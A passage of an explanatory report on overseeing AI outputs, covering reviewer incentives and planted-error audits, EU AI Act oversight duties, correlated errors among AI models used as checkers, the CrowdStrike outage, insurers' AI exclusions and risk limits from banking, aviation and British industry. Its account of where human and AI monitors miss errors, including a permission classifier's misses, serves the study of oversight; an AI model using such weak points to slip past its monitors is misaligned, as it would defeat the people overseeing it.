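Effort raises the reviewer's pay only when the AI has made an error, so the reviewer stops adding effort where $R\,p\,q'(e)=c'(e)$. To keep the effort constant as $p$ falls, the employer has to raise $R$ in proportion to $1/p$. In the simplest case, with $q(e)=e$ and $c(e)=e^2/2$, the reviewer's effort is $Rp$. For the reviewer to catch 80% of errors, the employer must then pay 8 per output if the AI errs 10% of the time, 80 if it errs 1% of the time and 800 if it errs 0.1% of the time, although the effort costs the reviewer only 0.32 in each case.

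Random spot checks don't solve this, and neither does paying reviewers for agreeing with each other. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. But for complicated rules, their proof guarantees only that pay grows with the logarithm of $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate, which is far slower than growth with $1/p$ itself.

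Most employers wouldn't raise pay a hundredfold. If the reward stays at 8 while the AI improves, the same formulas give these results:

| AI error rate | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Outputs wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 6.25% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.9% |

The first improvements make the final result worse, and the AI has to become four times as accurate before the pair does as well as it did at the start. After that, the average result improves, but severe failures may not become rarer. Suppose the AI's error rate fell to 1% because it got better at ordinary cases, while it still gets 10% of the rare severe cases wrong. A reviewer who can't tell ordinary cases from severe ones before looking now catches 8% of the errors in both. Errors then get through in 0.9% of ordinary cases instead of 2%, but in 9.2% of severe cases instead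 of 2%, which is more than four times as often, even though the AI got no worse at either kind of case.

The model makes the strong assumptions that reviewers care only about pay and effort and that pay can't fall below zero. If the employer could fine a reviewer 800 for each missed error, and the AI erred 0.1% of the time, base pay of 0.48 per output would cover the reviewer's effort and expected fines. No clerk could pay a fine equal to the base pay for more than 1,600 outputs. But a doctor or pharmacist who can lose a licence faces a similar penalty, so the problem is probably worst for reviewers with little to lose.

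Unlike the reviewers in the model, who don't look, the people in the nurse experiment looked and were still misled. If people miss the AI's errors because its prediction has changed how they see the case, paying them to try harder won't help much.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a sensible manager may delay adopting a better AI, let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had already used a model to show that an organisation that wants human effort may invest less in making its AI reliable. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) show in a model that more AI assistance can make results worse when people's skills depend on how much they practise. All three papers are theoretical, and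 none measures how far real reviewers behave this way.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

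These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The second group includes medical devices, so it would probably cover a hospital tool like the one in the nurse experiment. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish compliance standards.

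Writing those standards will be hard, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't specify how to measure effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two extremes. At one, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, has heard of automation bias and has a stop button. This costs little, but an overseer could pass and still miss nearly every error, because a nurse, for example, can't identify a wrong prediction just by knowing about automation bias in general.

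Alternatively, researchers can have overseers work with the system for a set period and count the errors the overseers catch. This experiment measures the right thing, but it requires specialists, and the results may not hold in another hospital or after a software update. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always justify what it did afterwards.

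In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. They also warn of an "illusion of human control", in which an overseer is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do so.

An experiment to measure how often an overseer misses the AI's errors would need planted errors, because natural ones can be too rare. If the AI errs once in 1,000 outputs, the overseer would have to review about 30,000 outputs to encounter 30 errors. Even if the overseer caught all 30, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they miss at most 10% of errors.

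### Giving the reviewer a better chance

One way an organisation can get more protection from people is to have them judge each case before they see the AI's answer. The nurse experiment gives indirect support for this, since unaided participants easily handled some of the cases the algorithm got wrong. If nurses had to record a rating before the prediction appeared, any change they made after seeing a misleading prediction would be visible, and a large difference between the rating and the prediction could trigger a review by a second nurse. The experiment didn't test this order, and a nurse might still abandon a correct first answer. The ScreenTrustCAD trial in breast screening, where the AI counted as a separate reader, offers some support from practice. However, a person who judges every case first saves no time.

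Another option is to give reviewers fewer cases, the ones the AI is more likely to get wrong. The tests of Claude Code's permission prompts and the laboratory searches for rare targets are fairly good evidence that people miss more when they have many cases to check and when what they are looking for is rare. Bastani and Cachon also recommend targeted review, because reviewers cost less to motivate when they can tell where the AI tends to fail.

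Whether targeting reduces total misses depends on how well the organisation can predict the AI's errors. Suppose, in line with the laboratory results, that a reviewer misses 35% of errors when checking everything, and 10% when checking a small selection in which errors are common. If the selection contains 80% of all errors, the reviewer catches 72% of the total, compared with 65% when checking everything. If it contains only 70%, the reviewer catches 63%. Targeting breaks even when the selection contains about 72% of all errors. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of targeting, since errors would probably be less common in a real selection than targets are in the laboratory.

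The MASAI trial, in which the AI chose which mammograms got a second reading, is the best practical evidence for targeting human review. But at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial doesn't show what happens when nobody looks at the unselected cases. The AI may make some of the worst errors with full confidence.

Planted errors address the incentive problem directly. In the scheme that Yin and colleagues propose, the employer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong in a share $\rho$ of tasks and pays a bonus $b$ for each planted error that the reviewer corrects. In the simple version of their model, with a reviewer who is neutral about risk, effort is then

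$$e=\rho\,b,$$

which doesn't depend on how often the AI errs by itself. With 5% of tasks planted and a bonus of 16, the reviewer again catches 80% of errors. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8, or 0.64 per task, and it stays at 0.64 even if the AI errs once in a million outputs. Paying for accuracy alone would cost 800 per output at an error rate of 0.1%.

This result is theoretical, and the paper's experiments used simulated reviewers who behave as the theory assumes. The evidence on real people is more mixed, since the bursts of frequent targets that reduced misses in the laboratory also raised false alarms. Yin and colleagues' model has no false alarms, because a reviewer who checks a correct output always leaves it correct. If a reviewer can only approve or refuse, they could collect every bonus by refusing everything, so the employer would also have to penalise wrong refusals.

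Even if reviewers respond badly to the bonus, an employer can plant errors to measure what share they catch. With 500 planted errors among 10,000 tasks, the employer can measure an 80% catch rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and it can measure the catch rate for severe errors separately if it plants enough of them. In live work, someone has to withdraw every planted error that the reviewer misses before it reaches a patient or customer.

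The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's output slightly or reusing real errors that people have caught. Reused errors are more realistic, but they include only the kinds people have already noticed.

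## Checkers that make the same mistakes

Planting errors shows how often a reviewer fails, but not whether the next reviewer fails on the same cases. A second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. When one AI model does the checking in many places, a mistake can also affect all of them at once, and an average miss rate doesn't show either problem.

### One model in a thousand hospitals

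Suppose a contaminated batch of a drug reaches 1,000 hospitals in the same week. Each hospital has its own human checker, who has a 2% chance of missing the contamination, independently of the others. On average, 20 hospitals miss it. If all the hospitals instead use one AI model that has the same 2% miss rate and gives the same answer everywhere, the average is still 20, but there is a 98% chance that no hospital misses it and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do.

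In general, if $N$ checks each have miss rate $p$, and the misses of any two have correlation $\rho$, the average number of misses is $Np$ and the variance is

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

The correlation affects only the variance. Replacing independent checkers ($\rho=0$) with one shared model ($\rho=1$) raises the standard deviation from about 4 hospitals to 140.

Even a model that is twice as accurate as people can therefore make the tail worse. If the shared model has only a 1% chance of missing the hazard, the comparison looks like this:

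| | Separate people | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 2% | 1% |
| Expected number of hospitals that miss | 20 | 10 |
| Chance that more than 40 miss | Less than 1 in 30,000 | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 miss | Practically zero | 1% |
| 99% expected shortfall (hospitals) | About 33 | 1,000 |

The 1% applies to each hazard. If ten new hazards arrive in a year, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gets past every hospital.

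As with Claude Code's classifier, relying on one shared model also removes the early warning that separate checkers would give each other. Keeping human checkers in 50 randomly chosen hospitals would partly restore that warning, and would raise the expected number of misses only from 10 to 10.5. Even if those checkers caught only half of the hazards that the model missed, an average of 25 hospitals would still raise the alarm.

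### Two checks with a shared cause

Engineers use a simple formula for two checks on the same case. They assume that a share $b$ of each check's misses comes from a cause that defeats both, and that the remaining misses are independent. If each check has miss rate $p$, both miss with probability

$$bp+\big((1-b)\,p\big)^2 .$$

With $p$ = 5% and $b$ = 20%, both checks miss 1% + 0.16% = 1.16% of the time. Two independent checks would both miss only 0.25% of the time. A third check with the same shared cause lowers the 1.16% only to 1.01%, because the shared 1% remains however many checks there are.

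Shared mistakes matter more as checks improve. With $p$ = 1% and the same $b$, both checks miss 0.21% of the time, which is 21 times the rate for independent checks. But making the checks more accurate can still reduce joint misses more than making them more varied. Starting from $p$ = 5% and $b$ = 20%, halving both miss rates lowers the joint rate to 0.54%, while halving the shared fraction lowers it only to 0.70%.

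Testing can't establish that checks are independent when they are very reliable. If two independent checks each miss one harmful case in 10,000, both would miss the same case once in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take 300 million harmful cases without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli make this argument about safety-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and they also reject simply assuming independence.

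### Programs that different people wrote

At lower levels of reliability, researchers can directly test whether programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

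Six of the programs never failed, and the worst passed 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, roughly ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The students made some of the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared angles by their cosines, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

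Running two programs would still have helped a great deal. From the published counts, a randomly chosen program failed on about 700 tests in a million, while two randomly chosen programs failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, that second figure would have been less than one, so the independence assumption was badly wrong. Even so, a second program would have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. The programs were short and written by students, so these rates may not apply to larger systems.

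In the 1980s, this method was too expensive for most uses, because five versions of a program cost about five times as much as one. AI has made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. Whether that improves reliability depends on how much AI models' mistakes overlap.

### How alike AI models err

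*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

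These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both were wrong. That joint miss rate matters more for a check that either stops an action or lets it through.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it. Nine models from seven developers judged how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it followed from it or contradicted it, in 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

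$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}\approx 2.2 .$$

At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2% (95% interval: 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. An error in the answer key would make every model look wrong, so the true rate of shared failure may be somewhat lower.

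Chen explains the gap with a version of the common-cause formula for many models. If a share $\pi$ of questions defeats every model, and each model otherwise errs independently with probability $\alpha$, then all $m$ models fail with probability

$$\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha^m .$$

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves $\pi$ unchanged. An organisation therefore has to measure the group's joint failures directly instead of estimating them from pairs.

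Multiple-choice tests may hide many of the failures that models share, because with enough models, one will usually pick the right option by luck. Chen tested models on 79 science questions and found none that every model got wrong when choosing from a list, but 10 that every model got wrong when writing its own answer. Approving or blocking an action is also a choice from a short list, but a reviewer who has to work out what could go wrong with a new product has no such list.

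Combining models by majority vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A check that stopped a case whenever any of the 15 objected would need only one model to catch an error, but it would also stop for every false alarm from any of them.

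### Whether more capable models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their wrong answers on multiple-choice tests, even after accounting for shared developers. In the 71-model set, agreement was more closely associated with accuracy than with having the same developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers compared the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

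$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}} .$$

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The score rose with accuracy even though the researchers compared only models from different developers. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Wrong answer keys might explain some of it, because they account for more of a model's apparent errors as it makes fewer real ones.

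Both studies used models at least two years old, and newer results vary with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had nearly unrelated patterns of error across 62 tasks (a correlation of 0.12), while the weaker models' patterns were almost identical. But in Kohli's test, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most similar errors of any pair (a correlation of 0.60). A company therefore can't assume that two models that make independent errors on one kind of work will also do so on another.

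Two models can make more similar mistakes and still miss fewer cases together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses an identity for the rate of joint misses that simplifies to $p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$ when both models have miss rate $p$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$. Suppose both models improve from a 20% miss rate to 10%, while the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share of cases that both miss falls from 8.8% to 5.5%, so the pair is safer. But the second model now catches only 45% of the first one's misses, down from 56%, and anyone who still assumes the misses are independent will put the joint miss rate at 1%.

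### Choosing a second model

An organisation can try to reduce the overlap by using another developer's model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models, five datasets and a method that reads a model's internal activity to determine whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the activity, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

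Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so an organisation would do better to test candidate pairs on its own cases than to choose by brand. The models' accuracy matters at least as much as how different they are. Reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because this method was more accurate.

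More elaborate attempts to select diverse groups have produced small gains at best. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), the most diverse groups of five models gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than equally capable groups, but the difference could be due to chance. Chen found that a mixed group of equally accurate models was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than repeated answers from one model.

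Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models whether a claim and its opposite are true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models label both claims true, they certainly share an error. This check takes very little compute, but it can't detect an error when both models consistently label the false claim true and the true claim false.

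### People share blind spots too

Human checkers often learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so the hospital example understates the chance that they all miss the same hazard. Suppose a share $b$ of their 2% miss rate comes from a cause shared by every hospital, such as a guideline that omits the hazard. The chance that all 1,000 hospitals miss it is then at least $b$ × 2%. At $b$ = 10%, that is 0.2%, a fifth of the shared model's 1%. At $b$ = 50%, people are as likely as the model to miss the hazard everywhere, and they also miss it more often on average.

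The value of $b$ for professionals is unknown, and it is probably highest for new hazards, which nobody's training covers. The English screening programme went more than four years without noticing that its computers didn't match its specification. People can also share blind spots with an AI. Testers of Claude Code's permission prompts were less likely to stop commands that the classifier missed.

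The limited evidence suggests that people's errors are less alike than those of AI models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. However, the same annotators' majority view defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three AI models on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on different questions typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

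### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, an automated check failed on millions of machines at once. The check was ordinary software, not AI. But as with the shared model in the hospital example, every customer depended on one check, and its mistake reached them all together.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new methods of attack. A program called the Content Validator checks each update before release. On 19 July, according to CrowdStrike, a bug in the validator let through an update with faulty data. The company released it to everyone at once, and Windows machines that installed it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

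The update relied on a template with 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The Hacker News (2024) calls this mismatch the most prominent of several shortcomings. Four earlier updates based on the same template had worked, and CrowdStrike cited them as one reason it trusted the new one. But its tests, according to Sologic, had never covered an update that had to match a specific value in the 21st input, so the earlier successes were no evidence about this fault.

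CrowdStrike already released new versions of the main program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but The Stack reports that it did not stage rapid content updates. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) records that about 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July. The company then improved its tests and began staging content updates too, with additional acceptance checks, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

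Staged release limits the damage from a bug the check misses, but it doesn't make the check more accurate. If an update goes to 1% of machines first, the same bug crashes about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% wait longer for protection from new attacks.

The method also works only if the fault becomes visible before the next stage begins. A crashed computer is obvious within minutes, but an update that made a screening AI miss one type of cancer could pass through every stage unnoticed.

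### How insurers have responded

Insurers rely on most of their customers not having a disaster in the same year. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a claim for 1 million, it expects to pay 10 million a year whether or not the claims are independent. With independent claims, 19 million is enough to cover them in 199 years out of 200. The insurer needs 1,000 million for the same level of coverage if one AI model's failure would trigger all the claims together.

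In late 2025, the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that correlated losses had become one of the industry's main concerns. WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim resulting from any use of AI, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. The law firm Fasken (2025) described insurers' fear that a single model failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, which traditional actuarial models aren't designed to handle.

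Exclusions have since spread, but unevenly. In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which leaves customers and insurers to dispute each claim. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, called for a more nuanced approach because broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

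These exclusions are weak evidence that correlated disasters are likely, because insurers also cite recent lawsuits over individual AI errors, and an insurer may refuse a risk because it has too little data to price it. But the exclusions show that some insurers would rather give up the premiums than cover a risk with losses they can't bound.

AI developers face the same limit. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). When an insurer excludes AI losses, the company that used the AI bears them or, if it can't pay, the people harmed do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses that private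 insurers can't absorb, modelled on the American law for nuclear accidents. It also proposes that licensed independent organisations verify AI systems against common standards, so that insurers have a basis for setting prices.

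## How finance, aviation and industrial safety limit rare disasters

An insurer can refuse a risk when it can't tell how large the losses might be, but regulators of banks, aircraft and chemical plants can refuse one only by banning the activity. They have therefore had to decide what probability of disaster is acceptable and how much it is worth spending to prevent one. They didn't write their rules for AI checks, but the rules can be applied to the choice between people and an AI in the opening worked example.

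### Banks: averaging the worst losses

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies must hold enough capital to absorb possible losses. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, used to set that capital by 99% value at risk. In the 2008 financial crisis, the capital proved too small for the losses. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) proposed 97.5% expected shortfall instead, and the committee adopted it in its final standard of January 2016.

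The committee objected to value at risk mainly because it doesn't capture the size of losses beyond the cut-off. The old rules also gave banks an incentive to take on tail risk. Suppose a trader sells protection against an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening in the next ten days. The bank collects a fee at once, and the possible payout, whether 10 million or 10 billion, adds nothing by itself to the bank's 99% value at risk. A manager whose bonus depended on the same measure would have a similar reason to buy a cheap AI check with rare but enormous misses.

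The change from 99% to 97.5% looks like a relaxation, but expected shortfall averages everything beyond its cut-off, so it is higher than value at risk at the same level. If losses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{99}=2.33\,\sigma,\qquad \mathrm{ES}_{97.5}=\frac{\varphi(1.96)}{0.025}\,\sigma=2.34\,\sigma .$$

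The new measure, 97.5% expected shortfall, requires almost the same capital as 99% value at risk when losses are normally distributed. It requires more when extreme losses are more common. For example, if the chance of exceeding a given loss falls with the square of its size, expected shortfall is about 26% higher. The Basel Committee also expected the new measure to give more stable results and often to be less sensitive to extreme outliers.

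Expected shortfall also has a theoretical advantage. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called measures with all four coherent. For a risk measure $\rho$ and uncertain losses $X$ and $Y$, they are:

- If $X$ is at least as large as $Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X)\ge\rho(Y)$.
- Adding a certain cost $c$ adds exactly $c$ to the risk: $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$.
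- Multiplying every loss by a positive number $k$ multiplies the risk by $k$: $\rho(kX)=k\,\rho(X)$.
- Combining two risks never produces more risk than the sum of the two: $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$.

The last property is called subadditivity. Embrechts and Wang describe it as the key difference between value at risk and coherent measures such as expected shortfall. Value at risk lacks it, as the three-organisation example in the opening section showed.

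A coherent risk measure can still rate a very large loss the same as a smaller, more likely one. If nothing else can go wrong, a 0.5% chance of losing 50 million and a 0.05% chance of losing 500 million both have a 99% expected shortfall of 25 million, because expected shortfall at that level is an ordinary average over the worst 1% of outcomes. A regulator who thinks that one loss of 500 million is worse than ten losses of 50 million needs another rule.

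The committee also changed the data that banks use. Before the crisis, banks estimated their risk from recent, calm markets, which left them with too little capital when conditions worsened. Under the 2013 proposal, a bank finds the worst 12 months for its portfolio in a record going back at least to 2005. Many prices don't have a record that long, so the bank uses a reduced set that does and scales the result up:

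$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathrm{ES}_{R,S}\times\frac{\mathrm{ES}_{F,C}}{\mathrm{ES}_{R,C}} .$$

Here $R$ and $F$ stand for the reduced and full sets of risk factors, and $S$ and $C$ for the stressed and current periods. An operator of an AI check could similarly calculate its losses using the miss rate from the worst conditions on record, such as the first months with a new hospital scanner, instead of the average miss rate.

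Banks had also overstated how much spreading their risks protected them. Correlations between markets are unstable and can jump in a crisis, so the committee proposed averaging the whole bank's expected shortfall with the sum of the expected shortfalls for each type of risk. If two types of risk each have an expected shortfall of 10 million and the bank calculates 12 million for both together, it would have to use 16 million, the average of 12 million and 20 million. This crude correction limits the damage if the bank has wrongly assumed that the two risks are unrelated. A regulator could apply the same correction to a company that claims its two AI checkers fail independently.

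### Why expected shortfall is hard to verify

Value at risk is easy to check against experience. If a bank's 99% figure for daily losses is right, losses will exceed it on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year, so a supervisor only has to count the days when they did. To check expected shortfall, the supervisor also needs to know how large the rare losses are, and the largest may not have happened yet.

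Suppose a bank's model predicts an average loss of 12 million on the worst 2.5% of days, which is about six days a year. Losses do average 12 million on 95% of those days, but they average 100 million on the other 5%, so the average across all of them, called the expected shortfall, is really 16.4 million. There is a 74% chance that a year has none of the larger losses, so the model would look accurate in most years even though its figure is more than a quarter too low.

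Comparing rival models is also difficult. Statisticians usually score forecasts with a penalty that is lowest on average when the forecast is the true figure. Such a penalty exists for value at risk, but the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that none exists for expected shortfall alone. (Later work found one for the two measures together.) Bank supervisors therefore set capital by expected shortfall but still test the models by counting the days when losses exceed value at risk.

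An organisation that wants to know its worst year in a hundred has far less data than a bank, because it gets one result a year instead of 250. It can calculate an expected shortfall from its miss rates, but it can't check the answer against experience.

Under the Basel Committee's proposal, a trading desk whose model performs badly in these tests must go back to a standard formula. This is a reversion trigger like the one for American railways. Every bank must calculate the standard formula even for desks whose models pass, so that the alternative is always ready.

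### Aircraft: one in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators limit the probability of each dangerous failure separately, and they set lower limits for failures with worse effects. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) updated its rule for the systems of large aircraft in *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and explained how manufacturers can comply in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
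|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The FAA lowers the acceptable probability of a failure a hundredfold with each step up in severity. This doesn't necessarily mean that it gives disasters extra weight. Even if every death counts equally, a crash that kills 300 people is 300 times as bad as a failure that kills one, so a hundredfold reduction could be smaller than needed to keep expected loss the same.

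The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the total equally:

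$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}.$$

The limit therefore depends on two rough estimates and an assumption. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable safety record. The agency stresses that the limit isn't a target for the accident rate. Because the limit is per flight hour, it allows more accidents when people fly more.

A second requirement is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The FAA exempts only failures that any experienced person would agree can't realistically happen, and it doesn't allow probability calculations in that judgement. Several failures count as one if the manufacturer can't show that they are independent.

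If two systems each fail about once in 31,600 hours and just 1% of those failures have a shared cause, the systems will fail together more than 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Under the FAA's approach, a manufacturer would have to show that two AI models' errors were independent before counting the models as separate protections, even if different companies had built them. Most tests of AI models have found that their errors aren't independent.

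The FAA also doesn't accept a low calculated probability as sufficient proof. Suppose engineers calculate a probability of one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in 10,000. The overall probability is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. For this reason the FAA expects manufacturers to use engineering judgement and service experience alongside the calculation. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't satisfy the rule.

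Manufacturers must also eliminate significant hidden failures where practical. If a system's failure would be catastrophic only when the crew receives no warning, the probability that it fails without warning must meet the one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to periodic inspections for finding hidden failures. An AI check that has stopped recognising one kind of tumour has this sort of failure, because it keeps returning results and nobody notices the problem.

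### British industry: limits plus costs and benefits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets an upper limit on risk and also requires companies to reduce risks that are already under the limit. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands. HSE normally rules out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits. People may accept a tolerable risk for the activity's benefits if the company has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is so small that HSE doesn't usually ask companies to reduce it further.

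HSE considers an individual's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. These are guidelines, and the upper limits seldom matter in practice. In 1999–2000, for example, the yearly risk of death in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000, well below the limit for workers.

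Limits on each person's risk can't prevent every intolerable disaster, because a chemical plant may pose a tiny risk to each neighbour but still be able to kill hundreds of them at once. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament.

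The limit applies to a whole industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site. A company can't meet it by dividing the plant and assessing each part separately. A comparable limit for AI would have to cover all the hospitals that use a model, since a fault in the model could affect them all at once. HSE warns that its figure applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit very different risks, such as a dam burst or a stadium crush.

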